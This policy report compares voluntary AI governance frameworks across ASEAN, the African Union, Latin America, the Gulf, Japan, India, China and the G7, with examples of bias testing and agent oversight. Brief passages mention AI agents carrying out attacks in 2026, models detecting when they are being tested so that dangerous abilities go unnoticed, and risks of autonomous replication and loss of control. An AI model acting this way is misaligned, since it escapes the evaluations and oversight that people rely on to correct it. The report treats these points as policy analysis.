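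Neither method is reliable by itself. People can alter some watermarks and strip some records from files, and criminals may add false labels to make fakes look genuine. ASEAN concludes that the technology also needs policies and enforcement, but leaves both to national governments. ASEAN itself would share good practice and assemble a repository of real examples. Singapore's framework also suggests two practical steps, persuading publishers and platforms to display the labels and distinguishing wholly synthetic images from lightly edited photos.

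These measures probably help honest publishers more than they prevent fraud. A newspaper can use a provenance record to show that a photo is authentic, but a scammer who clones a relative's voice will choose a tool that adds no label, and the victim on the phone has no record to check.

### Safety and alignment research

ASEAN acknowledges that researchers still can't guarantee how generative systems will behave. It recommends convening researchers, identifying regional research priorities and connecting national AI safety institutes. It also wants to use those institutes to join international discussions. The recommendation includes no research budget or specific technical problem for the region to work on.

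AI Verify Foundation is much more specific about the science. It describes "forward alignment", which means developing a model to follow human intentions, for example by training it on feedback about its answers. "Backward alignment" means checking the finished model. The foundation mentions testing whether a model can copy itself without help ("autonomous replication") or plan over long periods, and interpretability research, which involves examining the inside of a neural network to find the source of bad behaviour. The aim is to ensure that human control keeps pace with present risks and "future catastrophic risks". ASEAN's research section has no comparable list of abilities to test for.

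### The Roadmap to 2030

ASEAN also has a plan, the Responsible AI Roadmap 2025-2030, for building the capacity needed to apply its guides. It adopted the Roadmap on 5 March 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap 2025-2030 was adopted*). The consultancy Access Partnership developed much of the material, with funding from the American aid agency USAID. The Roadmap lists actions for ASEAN's own bodies and separate actions for member states, which vary with how prepared each country is.

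A government assesses itself against 40 criteria in four areas: governance structures, human-centricity, risk management and communication with stakeholders. Each criterion is worth up to three points, so each area has a maximum of 30. A score of 0–10 makes a country "emerging" in that area, 11–20 "promising" and 21–30 "advanced". A country that scored 23 for governance structures and 8 for risk management would review its existing AI rules in light of new developments while still building basic tools for monitoring risk. Separate scores are more useful than a single national grade because a country with a good AI strategy may have nobody to carry it out.

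ASEAN did not score any member state, because it did not want to rank them. That makes the method easier to accept but leaves the Roadmap without a baseline against which outsiders could measure progress. An indicative chart sets the short term at two years, the medium term at three and the long term at four, with some overlap, but governments are free to depart from it.

For workforce skills, the short-term steps are to set up a regional framework and identify missing skills. Training programmes start in the medium term and expand in the long term. Measures of progress include enrolment, tests before and after training, certificates, and the share of certified people who find AI work within six months. None of these has a numerical target. Some measure activity more than results, and one, the number of companies adopting AI, does not measure how carefully they use it.

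The Roadmap's eight top priorities include public-sector skills, start-ups, digital infrastructure, data sharing and a stronger voice in global talks. None covers testing advanced models, although the longer list of actions includes risk-mitigation tools and cybersecurity. ANTARA News' *ASEAN's 2045 vision powered by technology transformation* reports that ASEAN is institutionalising the Roadmap's implementation through its new safety network, ASEAN AI Safe, which could bring the Roadmap's priorities closer to work on AI safety.

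### How far the texts cover severe risks

The Expanded Guide's section on severe risks, which ASEAN marks "for future consideration", is more explicit about the possible harms than Singapore's 2024 framework. It mentions that AI could give malicious actors information about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or help them carry out cyber-attacks. It also discusses whether AI could become independent of human constraint, and whether self-improving agents might pursue goals that harm people.

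The guidance leaves a gap between describing these dangers and acting on them. For example, the Expanded Guide sets no capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which stricter safeguards begin to apply, such as when a model can give real help to someone making a biological weapon. AI Verify Foundation doesn't set one either, but it sees room for policymakers to define risk thresholds and wants developers to tell governments more about advanced models with implications for national security.

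ASEAN treats loss of control as a matter for continued study. In January 2025, it reported that experts disagreed about when or whether AI could become fully autonomous, but broadly agreed that existing technology could not. The 2026 attacks by Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents make that assessment look outdated, though they fell well short of permanent escape from human control.

The Expanded Guide sets no specific duties for frontier developers. ASEAN suggests that any future regional framework on shared responsibility should, where useful, align with the Hiroshima Process code, a voluntary G7 code for organisations that develop advanced AI. The Guide does not ask developers to sign that code, report dangerous test results or delay a release. The recommendation most clearly linked to frontier risks is that security guidelines should consider AI-written phishing messages and code, which covers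 part of the cyber threat but not biological weapons or loss of control.

### Singapore's guidance on AI agents

An AI agent plans a series of steps and uses software tools to carry them out, so a mistake can change a database or send a payment. Singapore launched guidance for such systems at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to its digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). The guidance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

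IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), revised in May after feedback from more than 60 companies, distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is what the agent can do, which depends mainly on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how freely it decides what to do, which depends on its instructions and how closely people supervise it. A bank's agent that can only read account records has a small action-space even if it works unsupervised. If the bank also lets it issue refunds, the action-space grows, and the bank might limit the agent's autonomy by requiring human approval for refunds above a certain amount.

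IMDA asks organisations to do four things:

- Limit the risks at the planning stage, taking into account whether the agent's actions are reversible.
- Assign responsibility to particular people, and require approval for high-stakes or irreversible steps.
- Test the agent before use, introduce it gradually and keep monitoring it.
- Tell users what the agent can do and which data it can access, and train employees to oversee it.

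The framework also develops ASEAN's earlier warning about reviewers who approve everything. IMDA accepts that people can't continuously watch agents at scale, so it recommends choosing which moments need approval and then testing whether reviewers check what they approve. An organisation can track how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, because someone who approves hundreds of complicated payments within seconds of each request is probably not reading them.

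It is unclear whether ASEAN has taken up this guidance. At the launch, MDDI mentioned Singapore's leadership of the WG-AI but did not announce a regional version. In May, Development Asia (2026) listed the extension to generative AI among ASEAN's governance projects. In July, ASEAN's Secretary-General called the 2024 Guide the region's "baseline standard" and said the 2025 supplement deepened that commitment (ASEAN, *SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance*, 2026). ASEAN adapted Singapore's framework for older AI after about four years and reused the structure of Singapore's generative AI framework within about eight months, so a regional text on agents would fit the pattern.

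### Which risks a region of deployers should put first

ASEAN has reasons for putting fraud, deepfakes and bias first. It describes the six main risks as present and well documented, with known ways to reduce them, whereas highly advanced models are not widespread in the region. The local models in its use cases support this. Thailand's government is investing about US$3 million in ThaiLLM. PhoGPT has 3.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and VinAI did not intend it to compete commercially with the largest models. Duties for frontier developers would therefore fall almost entirely on companies outside the region. A small ministry has little leverage over those companies, but it can warn people about cloned voices or help banks test a chatbot in Thai.

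But being a deployer doesn't protect a country from frontier risks. A foreign model that helps someone plan a cyber-attack can harm a hospital in Jakarta as easily as one in California. Companies also create some of the risk when they connect a model to their payment systems or customer records. Even the Expanded Guide doesn't clearly separate present risks from future ones, since it lists scams and sexual deepfakes as both ordinary and frontier risks.

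The disagreement is partly about what deployers can control. They can't remove dangerous knowledge from a model that someone else trained, and they usually can't see how its developer tested it. But they can limit an agent's permissions, demand test results before buying and report failures. These precautions also help against fraud and data leaks, so they needn't take much away from the region's more immediate priorities.

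That supports ASEAN's order of priorities but not its lack of practical steps on severe risks. The bloc could, for example, recommend that governments and banks ask for evidence of dangerous-capability testing before they buy an advanced model. This wouldn't require a frontier laboratory or a binding law. The ASEAN Secretary-General warned in his July speech that the longer AI develops without universal rules, the harder it becomes to steer towards safety. Universal rules would reach developers that Southeast Asian governments can't. Until such rules exist, purchasing conditions are among the few ways a region of deployers can influence those developers.

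## Non-binding frameworks in other regions and countries

ASEAN wrote its first guide mainly for companies, and it includes a form that a bank, for example, can fill in. The African Union (AU), a body of 55 states, wrote its strategy mainly for governments. The strategy would be of little use to a bank, but a ministry that has never dealt with AI could take most of a work plan from it.

Voluntary frameworks elsewhere vary just as much. They can be compared by who wrote them, who is supposed to act on them, what those people should do, how anyone checks progress, and how far they cover severe risks.

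### The African Union's strategy

African Union (AU) ministers adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) in Accra in July 2024. An AU committee on communications had asked for a working group on AI in 2019 and approved an outline of the strategy in November 2023. The AU Commission, the bloc's secretariat, held online consultations in April 2024. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, gave technical support.

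The final text followed the outline by about eight months. The AU adopted its binding convention on cybersecurity and personal data in 2014, but the convention entered into force only in June 2023 because it needed national ratifications, which the strategy did not require.

The African Union addresses its call for action to its own Commission, member states, the private sector and development partners. It asks states to write national AI strategies, train specialists and develop rules for advanced systems. It asks companies to invest in AI and help build datasets, computing capacity and skills. It doesn't ask them to test their products or report failures, whereas much of ASEAN's guidance covers precautions of this sort.

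The AU recommends that governments start with their existing laws. A hypothetical health ministry that wants to use AI to read chest scans for tuberculosis would first check how data protection and consumer law apply, and whether those laws need amending. It would then look for gaps. The AU mentions two that are relevant here, the approval of AI as a medical device and standards for public purchasing. Before launch, the ministry would assess the likely effects on patients, possibly with UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment, and consult the communities concerned. After launch, it would list the system in a public register, with any incidents and instructions for making a complaint.

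Patients, like anyone else, could look up entries in that register, whereas a bank can keep its completed ASEAN template private. The AU also wants member states to set up independent institutions that oversee the use of AI, enforce standards as they emerge and provide redress. These recommendations call for binding national rules, although the AU's text is not itself binding.

The strategy's most unusual proposal is a regional AI Ethics Board, which would review applications from research groups that want to develop "novel, large-scale AI systems" with a potentially significant impact on African societies. This review would happen much earlier than most of the safeguards in ASEAN's guidance, which begin when a company is planning a particular product. But the strategy is voluntary, so it can't oblige developers to apply, and the developers of the largest models are mostly in the United States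 and China. As written, the board would have the most influence over African research groups that needed its approval for funding or reputation.

#### Risks by type

The AU sorts the risks of AI into four groups:

- Environmental risks include carbon emissions, electronic waste and the use of scarce fresh water to cool data centres.
- System-level risks are bias and the misuse of personal data.
- Structural risks include job losses, wider gender gaps and unequal access to AI.
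- Risks to African values include disinformation, foreign influence on democracy and the misappropriation of indigenous knowledge.

*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) contrasts this with the EU's method, which sorts systems by risk. It connects the AU's attention to the environment with Africa's experience of pollution from mining and oil.

The two methods serve different purposes. A chatbot that advises farmers could fall into all four of the AU's groups, since it uses energy, may give some farmers worse advice than others, could displace human advisers and might repeat traditional knowledge without permission. The groups are a useful checklist for a ministry deciding what to study, but they don't show whether the chatbot needs stricter controls than the tuberculosis system. To follow the AU's recommendation of "risk-based" regulation as well, member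 states would have to add the levels themselves.

The structural group also includes the risk that Africa will miss out on AI, which rarely comes up in safety debates. The continent has about 18% of the world's population but an estimated 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, according to Capital FM's *Africa is racing to write AI rules, but who are they for?* A 2025 study it cites found that major models supported only 42 of roughly 2,000 African languages, and only four of those consistently. For a government in that position, a rule that delays a useful system has an obvious downside. This helps explain why so much of the strategy concerns electricity, broadband, data and skills.

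#### Progress since 2024

The AU planned to implement the strategy in two phases. The first, in 2025 and 2026, was for setting up institutions, writing national strategies and raising money. A review in 2027 would guide the second phase, which would start in 2028 and contain the main projects.

The AU intends to build an African AI readiness index and a public dashboard. The index would track each country's progress in the priority areas of its own national strategy. This allows for differences between countries but makes them harder to compare, because a state with modest plans could appear to be doing better than one with ambitious plans. A state without a strategy would have nothing to be measured against. ASEAN's Roadmap, by contrast, gives every government the same 40 criteria, but governments score themselves.

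The strategy remains current AU policy. At a conference in Addis Ababa in May 2025, the AU Commission and participants from African governments called on all countries to base their AI policies, laws and regulations on the strategy "as well as their own national conditions". In the communiqué, the participants also advocated a continental governance mechanism and asked the Commission to write another AI policy for Africa.

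Eleven months later, much of what the strategy planned was still not in place. In the African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026), ministers welcomed the strategy and asked member states to implement it faster. They asked the Commission to speed up work on an African fund for AI and to finish a common African position on AI, peace and security. They also told it to "explore" setting up a centre of excellence. The first phase had produced some institutions, such as an AI advisory group that was already working on governance, peace and security. In May 2026, the OECD's database entry on the strategy, *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), still listed the readiness index and the review as planned.

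National AI strategies have spread since the AU adopted its own. The AU counted six countries with stand-alone strategies at the time, and a year later, in July 2025, Okolo and Raji counted about 13 with strategies or draft policies. The two counts aren't directly comparable because the second includes drafts, and some of those countries would have acted without the AU strategy.

Okolo and Raji describe the strategy as non-binding guidance that lays the foundation for a binding regional instrument. Later statements by AU bodies are consistent with this reading. In April 2026 the African Union Peace and Security Council advocated the gradual development of AI "frameworks/charter" that would follow international humanitarian law and keep meaningful human control. A charter could become a treaty, but the Council set no date and didn't say whether the charter should be binding.

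#### Safety, security and existential risk

The AU framework has a separate section on AI safety, but it mostly uses the word to mean security. It describes a safe system as one that unauthorised people cannot get into, that does not leak data, and whose operators find and fix breaches promptly. This description covers a hacker who steals patient records from the tuberculosis system, but not a model that works as designed and helps someone make a weapon.

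The list of threats that follows is broader and includes cyber-attacks, fraud, child sexual abuse images, failures in physical infrastructure, and synthetic media that weaken trust in government. The African Union took the list from a British government paper on generative AI, published with a larger discussion paper on frontier AI. British work on frontier risks therefore reached an African policy text within months, although the AU used the parts closest to its existing concerns about elections, violence and crime.

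The AU pays more attention to military AI than ASEAN does, which left it out of its Guide. The AU warns that a system might wrongly predict a conflict and lead one state to put its forces on alert. A neighbour's system would then detect the alert and recommend the same, and each side's precautions would seem to confirm the other's fears. In 2021, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights had already called on states to maintain human control over AI and proposed making this a human rights principle.

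The AU treats the most severe risks mainly as a subject for diplomacy. It wants its Commission to lead Africa's part in global debates on the "future planetary and existential risks of AI", but doesn't explain which risks it means. The section on safety doesn't discuss biological weapons or models that escape human control.

Some of the proposed institutions could still take up these subjects. The AU plans an annual conference on AI safety and security, a centre of excellence to analyse risks, and African-led research on long-term dangers. It also suggests rewards for people who find serious faults in AI systems. If the centre opened with enough money and staff, it could test foreign models for dangerous abilities without any change to the strategy.

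### Latin America and the Gulf

Latin American ministers and senior officials agreed on the Santiago Declaration at an October 2023 meeting that Chile hosted with UNESCO and the regional development bank CAF. According to the African Union, the declaration represents 20 nations and draws on UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. It aims to advance cooperation on AI governance and regulation and to improve the region's capacity to benefit from AI.

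A second meeting, in Uruguay in October 2024, produced the Montevideo Declaration and a roadmap for joint work. The roadmap matters because a declaration by itself gives officials few immediate tasks. The 2024 declaration is easy to confuse with one that AI researchers issued in Montevideo in 2023 without government backing.

The Latin American process depends more on repeated meetings than on a permanent organisation. ASEAN and the AU each have a secretariat that can continue work on a document between summits, while the countries that met in Santiago and Montevideo rely more on the next host and on outside bodies such as UNESCO and CAF. A change of government in the host country could slow the work, but the arrangement also lets willing states proceed without waiting for a whole bloc.

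Both declarations concentrate on ethics, rights and development. They don't provide a procedure for companies to assess a credit model or a threshold at which frontier developers should delay a release. Their main use is to give governments an agreed starting point for national rules and later negotiations.

Gulf states have both common guidance and national texts. Of the national texts, Saudi Arabia's AI Ethics Principles, from the kingdom's data and AI authority, have the clearest claim to cover safety. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) describes them as emphasising "the safety and reliability of AI systems". This treats safety as a quality of the product, as the 2024 ASEAN Guide does.

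The Saudi authority also sorts AI systems by risk, from little or none to unacceptable. This gives developers more direction than a list of values alone, and it resembles the EU's method without the fines. Gulf governments can also influence developers as major investors in AI and major buyers of it. A ministry can make a voluntary principle a condition of a contract, as long as its purchasing staff know how to check compliance.

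### Japan, India and China

National governments can write more detailed voluntary frameworks than regional bodies because they don't need their neighbours' agreement. They can also link these frameworks to existing regulators and laws.

Japan's economy and communications ministries merged three earlier guides into the AI Guidelines for Business, published in April 2024, and have revised the text since. The guidelines cover three roles: developers, providers who build AI into a product or service, and businesses that use it. ASEAN's guide covers only developers and deployers, so the role of a firm that adapts an American model and sells the result to banks is clearer under the Japanese guidelines.

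All three groups share ten principles, including safety, fairness, privacy and education. Companies fill in checklists themselves to help turn the principles into procedures. The ministries took extra items for developers of the most advanced systems from the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which the G7 countries agreed in 2023 under Japan's presidency. The Japanese guidelines cover severe risks mostly through these items. Under the G7 code, developers should consider whether their models could copy themselves, enable cyber-attacks, or help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

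In November 2025, India's IT ministry published its AI Governance Guidelines, based on the work of an expert committee. Their seven principles, which the committee calls sutras, include "innovation over restraint". The committee saw no need for a separate AI law for now. It recommended using existing law, amending it where gaps appear, and relying on voluntary measures by companies.

Much of India's text concerns what the state should build, which makes it closer to the AU's text than to Japan's in that respect. The committee proposed a governance group drawn from across government, an expert committee to advise it, and a technical role for India's AI Safety Institute. It also proposed a national database of AI incidents. The database could be used to warn other users of a faulty model, which ASEAN's guidance does not provide for, but only if companies had a reason to report their own failures.

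The Indian committee lists loss of control among the risks, together with malicious use, bias and threats to national security. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), the minister responsible, Ashwini Vaishnaw, supports three frontier safety measures: model evaluations, dangerous-capability thresholds and "if-then" commitments, under which a developer promises certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability. He also writes that for India and the Global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion and to the readiness of institutions. The foreword commits the Indian government to less than its guidelines do, and the guidelines do not specify the thresholds.

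China's AI Safety Governance Framework is the most technical of the three. The country's internet regulator released version 2.0 in September 2025, a year after the first. Chinese cybersecurity bodies wrote it for developers, service providers and users, and it matches specific risks to technical and organisational measures.

Version 2.0 groups risks by origin: those inherent in the technology, those that arise from its use, and wider effects on society. It also grades the severity of risks by a system's setting, capability and number of users. It would therefore treat a model that suggests films differently from one that controls part of a power grid, even if they shared the same code. The AU also groups risks by origin but does not grade their severity.

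The framework directly addresses severe risks, including the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the possibility that people lose control of advanced systems. In a report co-led by someone from the University of Cambridge, the Chinese-led World Internet Conference presents China's recent governance texts as offering basic guidelines for trustworthy AI "to address the risks of technological loss of control". Given who wrote it, the report is better evidence of how China wants others to see these texts than of how Chinese companies apply them.

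"Non-binding" also means something different in China. Companies there already have legal duties under rules on generative AI services and on labels for synthetic content, both of which the World Internet Conference cites. The regulator behind the voluntary framework can write binding rules later, so a Chinese developer reading it has more reason to pay attention than a Vietnamese company reading the ASEAN Guide, even though neither text carries a penalty.

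### The G7 reporting framework

In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct. Participating companies answer a set list of questions about how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes the answers online. Under all the frameworks described earlier, companies' answers stay internal unless a national regulator asks for them.

The questions fall into seven areas:

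- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and protecting information
- reporting on what advanced systems can and cannot do
- organisational governance and the handling of incidents
- marking and tracing AI-generated content
- research on safety
- work that serves wider human interests.

Both participation and the code itself are voluntary. Publishing the reports puts pressure on companies, because customers, journalists and rivals can read their claims and ask about missing answers. A company that later contradicts its report also risks embarrassment.

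Twenty organisations had submitted reports when the OECD analysed them in September 2025. They included several large Japanese companies and a good share of the best-known American developers, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Twenty is still a small number for a scheme open to organisations anywhere. Some participants train frontier models, while others mainly build services on models from elsewhere, so a question about dangerous capabilities can be central for one company and barely relevant to another.

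The G7 reports are easier to compare than the frontier safety frameworks that companies design for themselves, because companies answer the same questions in each report. Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. A reader comparing how two of these frameworks handle incidents has to find the relevant passages first, while in the G7 reports they are in the same place.

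The answers are still hard to compare closely because companies reply largely in their own words and the OECD doesn't score or audit the replies. Asked how it evaluates risks, one company could describe a test, its result and the threshold for action, while another could answer the same question by saying that a committee reviews every model. A reader could tell which reply was more detailed, but not which company's models were safer, and a candid company might look worse than a vague one.

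This limit comes from the questions as much as from the companies. The G7 could ask for the name and date of each test and the score that would delay a release. Companies would probably object that some results are commercially sensitive or could help attackers. But an outside buyer would learn more from a few specific answers like these than from several pages of general description.

### Comparing the designs

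| Framework | Written by | Mainly for | Main request | Check on progress | Severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AU strategy, 2024 | AU Commission, with UNESCO support | Governments | Build capacity, strategies and laws | Planned index and 2027 review | Cyber and military risks; existential risk in passing |
| Santiago and Montevideo declarations, 2023 and 2024 | Ministers and senior officials | Governments | Cooperate on ethics and regulation | Roadmap and further meetings | Little |
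| Saudi AI Ethics Principles | National data and AI authority | Developers and users | Apply principles according to risk | Mostly self-assessment | Safety as product quality |
| Japan's guidelines, 2024 | Two ministries | Developers, providers and business users | Apply ten principles | Company checklists | Covered through the G7 code |
| India's guidelines, 2025 | Expert committee for the IT ministry | Government and companies | Use existing law and voluntary safeguards | Proposed institutions and incident database | Includes loss of control |
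| China's framework 2.0, 2025 | Cybersecurity bodies under the internet regulator | Developers, providers and users | Match safeguards to graded risks | Little of its own; binding rules exist alongside | Includes weapons and loss of control |
| G7 reporting framework, 2025 | G7 and OECD | Developers of advanced AI | Publish answers to set questions | Public reports without an audit | Covers dangerous capabilities |

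The frameworks overlap most in their principles. Fairness, privacy, transparency, accountability and human oversight appear in almost all of them, partly because the frameworks draw on the same earlier texts. UNESCO helped with both the African and the Latin American work, and ASEAN consulted UNESCO's recommendation. Similar wording is therefore weak evidence that one region persuaded another, since both may have copied from a third source.

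Most of the frameworks also favor building on existing law, and nearly all rely on self-assessment. Companies complete their own forms, and governments report on their own strategies. The AU comes closest to an exception because it proposes independent national oversight bodies, but it depends on each state to create one.

The frameworks differ more sharply in their intended readers. A text for companies can offer a procedure that they could start using the next day. A text for governments works more slowly, through budgets, institutions and statutes, but it may lead to rules that companies must follow. This makes the two kinds hard to rank. The AU's strategy, for example, will have done more than a company checklist that few firms use if it leads ten countries to pass good laws, but less if no such laws follow.

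Coverage of severe risks also differs. It is fullest in some places with frontier developers, as China's framework and the G7's code show. India and ASEAN fit this pattern less well, and ASEAN described weapons and loss of control in 2025 although its members mostly deploy foreign models. Timing seems to explain part of the difference. Apart from Japan's guidelines, which borrowed from the G7, the texts here that discuss loss of control date from 2025, when models were more capable and officials knew the subject better. The AU's 2027 review will be a fair test of this explanation, because the AU could then add such risks without negotiating a new strategy.

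All these frameworks are weakest at verification, and the technology is making verification harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to detect when someone is testing them, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed before release. A company could then complete a checklist or a G7 report honestly and still be wrong about its own model. Publishing more answers won't fix that unless someone outside the company can also run the tests.

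## How governments and companies use the guidance

Brunei is the clearest case of a government taking up the ASEAN Guide, which it seems to have used as a model for its own. Fong (2024), in *From Paper to Practice*, compared national policies four months after the ASEAN Guide came out and found that Brunei had no policy on AI governance and had not raised the subject in its digital plans. The OECD's *Transitioning ASEAN towards the AI era*, which reviews the position in December 2025, lists a 2024 Guide on AI Governance and Ethics from Brunei's communications regulator. It has the same title as ASEAN's, is also voluntary, and sets out national principles in line with ASEAN's discussions.

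In most other member states the Guide's influence is harder to find, because governments already had plans of their own.

### National guidance

Fong found that by June 2024, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand had all taken concrete steps towards AI governance policies. ASEAN's regional guidance was only four months old by then, so it can't explain much of that. National policies also influenced the guidance, since ASEAN's drafters had consulted national documents from five members.

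Malaysia's National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics, like the ASEAN Guide, propose voluntary ethical standards. The OECD describes them as designed to align with international principles, citing its own AI Principles as an example. It doesn't mention ASEAN, but this is weak evidence against ASEAN's influence because the OECD had an obvious reason to notice the link to its own work. Malaysia's National AI Office, set up in 2024, coordinates policy across government. Such an office gives voluntary guidelines a better chance of being followed because someone is responsible for promoting them.

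Indonesia has concentrated on building an AI industry. The three action plans in its 2025 roadmap cover talent, research and computing power; AI in priority sectors; and financing. This focus makes the roadmap more like the African Union's strategy than the ASEAN Guide. Indonesia's ethical guidance was voluntary and addressed only businesses when Fong reviewed it. According to the Lowy Institute, the government has since announced plans for a regulation on the use of AI.

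Thailand's digital ministry issued guidelines on generative AI in 2024, before ASEAN published its supplement on the subject. Thailand had relied on voluntary standards until then, but is now considering draft principles for an AI law that would sort systems by risk and set up an AI Governance Center.

| Country | OECD's stage, December 2025 | Main approach | Outside model that the OECD names |
|---|---|---|---|
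| Singapore | Established framework | Voluntary frameworks and testing tools | None |
| Malaysia | Established framework | Voluntary guidelines | OECD AI Principles, among others |
| Vietnam | Established framework | Binding law | EU AI Act |
| Indonesia | Advanced discussions | Strategy and roadmap | None |
| Philippines | Advanced discussions | Strategy and roadmap | None |
| Thailand | Advanced discussions | Voluntary guidelines and a draft law | None |
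| Brunei | Ongoing discussions | Voluntary guide | ASEAN discussions |
| Cambodia and Laos | Ongoing discussions | Strategies in draft | None |
| Myanmar | Beginning discussions | Strategy planned | None |

The OECD's stages classify countries by how far they have developed their AI policy, not by how closely they follow ASEAN's guidance. Brunei ranks below Indonesia because it has no finished AI strategy, even though its guide is the closest to ASEAN's.

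Similar documents may also differ in ways that matter to a company. Fong found that the national texts partly matched the ASEAN Guide but none covered all of it, which makes the national approaches harder to connect later. She also called implementing national guidelines, and especially enforcing them, a key challenge.

### National law in Vietnam and the Philippines

Vietnam wrote AI rules into its Law on Digital Technology Industry in 2025, then replaced most of them later that year with a separate Law on AI. The OECD describes the new law as "inspired by the EU AI Act", citing Vietnam Briefing, a publication for investors.

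Vietnam's risk classes are closer to the EU's than to ASEAN's because they are set in a statute. Both the EU and ASEAN sort AI by risk, but under the ASEAN Guide a company rates its own system, and the rating affects only how closely people should supervise it. In the EU, legislators define the categories, and a system's category determines which legal duties apply.

Vietnam's legislators adapted the EU's approach, giving more weight to national sovereignty, control over data and domestic infrastructure. Their law is also partly an industrial policy. It provides for a National AI Development Fund and a sandbox in which companies can try out new systems, and it requires the prime minister to review the national AI strategy at least every three years.

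There is no comparable evidence that Vietnam's drafters drew on the ASEAN Guide. The regional discussions may have familiarised officials with AI governance, but following EU policy news would have done the same.

It is unclear whether the AI bills in the Philippine Congress owe more to ASEAN or to the EU. The OECD's account of Philippine policy covers a 2024 roadmap and a 2025 strategy. The roadmap treats legal uncertainty as a barrier to using AI and proposes clear guidelines, which doesn't favour either model. The bills' wording would be better evidence. A list of banned uses and a regulator with power to fine companies would suggest that the bills follow the EU's AI Act. Risk ratings based on severity and probability, with matching levels of human oversight, would point to the ASEAN Guide or its Singaporean source.

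### A common baseline for banks

A bank that uses the same loan model in four countries may have to document it in four ways. The ASEAN Banking Council, which brings together the region's banking associations, wants to reduce such differences. In November 2026, it endorsed a phase of work that will produce a roadmap of what the project should deliver, in what order, and who is responsible, according to the Daily Tribune. Banks do not yet have a common baseline to follow.

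A council committee will also collect practices for managing AI risks, including those from AI that customers and other counterparties use. This goes beyond the 2024 Guide, which mostly concerns a company's own systems. For example, a bank that follows the Guide could still lose money to someone who uses a deepfake to pass an identity check.

Banking associations can't punish a member that ignores the baseline, but national supervisors license and inspect banks. If a central bank told its inspectors to ask for the baseline documents, banks would find the voluntary text hard to ignore, even without a new AI law. Older institutions often do this sort of work. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined places that regulate AI but host no frontier developer, and found that four in five of the bodies involved had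 mandates older than general-purpose AI.

Banking is probably the most promising sector for this approach, because banks already keep records for inspectors and many operate across borders. A recruitment agency that screens job applicants with AI may have no comparable regulator.

### From principles to tests

The ASEAN Guide recommends that a bank check its loan model for bias but doesn't include a test for doing so. Singapore's AI Verify toolkit provides one. The government launched the toolkit in 2022 and made it open source in 2023, so any company can run it on its own computers without handing over its model or data.

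AI Verify covers eleven principles, including fairness, robustness, explainability and human oversight. In the process checks, a company reports what it has done about each principle and what evidence it has. For human oversight, the bank might submit its rule that a loan officer decides every refusal, along with those officers' training records. For fairness, explainability and robustness, the software can also test the model itself.

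Suppose the hypothetical bank in the 2024 Guide's template tests its new model on the applications of 1,000 men and 1,000 women who repaid their loans. The model wrongly refuses 20 of the men and 40 of the women. The bank already knew that the overall error rate was 3%, but it learns from the test that the model is twice as likely to refuse a creditworthy woman as a creditworthy man.

To test robustness, the software alters the input data and measures how much the model's accuracy falls. To test explainability, it estimates how much each piece of information affected the predictions. The bank might learn that an applicant's home district matters more than her income, which would be a reason to check for indirect discrimination. The toolkit then combines the test results and process checks in a report.

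AI Verify doesn't set a pass mark, and the choice of measure can change whether a model appears fair. The model in this example approves 98% of the creditworthy men and 96% of the creditworthy women. It would easily satisfy the four-fifths rule, because the women's approval rate is about 98% of the men's. A bank could truthfully report only that figure and omit that the model wrongly refuses creditworthy women twice as often as creditworthy men. The sample also contains only people to whom the bank lent money in the past, so it can't show how the model treats creditworthy applicants whom the bank used to refuse.

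These tests suit models that classify or predict. For chatbots, Singapore offers Project Moonshot, a separate toolkit that ASEAN included in its generative AI supplement.

#### How crosswalks save work

A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of one governance framework to those of another. In 2023, Singapore and the American standards agency NIST published one for AI Verify and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, both voluntary. NIST asks organisations to evaluate fairness and bias and to document the results. A bank whose AI Verify report already contains such an evaluation can use it as evidence for both frameworks.

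A crosswalk saves more work when the frameworks overlap more. If a foreign customer asked the bank to meet a framework with 40 requirements, and a crosswalk matched 30 of them to work the bank had already done, only 10 would need new work. Without the crosswalk, the bank's lawyers would have to find the overlap themselves.

Small companies have the most to gain. Fong cites evidence that larger organisations spend more on compliance in total, but the smallest firms spend the most per employee. If following a framework costs US$50,000, for example, that is US$10 per employee in a company of 5,000 and US$5,000 in a company of ten. According to the Lowy Institute, about 97% of businesses in ASEAN are micro, small or medium-sized, and they produce nearly 45% of the region's GDP. The institute considers interoperability crucial for these businesses to trade and invest across borders.

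Two frameworks that a crosswalk lists as covering the same subject may still require different levels of proof. A bank's own fairness test might be enough under one, while the other requires an independent test. A match in a crosswalk doesn't satisfy a legal duty either. A company that sells a high-risk system in the EU has to follow the AI Act's procedures whatever its AI Verify report shows, unless EU law recognises the test.

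### The digital economy pact

ASEAN's members signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement in Manila on 14 November 2026, as planned, after negotiations that began in September 2023. The Straits Times' *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* reports that the pact replaces a 2019 agreement on electronic commerce and enters into force 180 days after signing, which would be mid-May 2027. National procedures could complicate that timeline. A Philippine trade official told BusinessWorld in March that her country would have to ratify the agreement.

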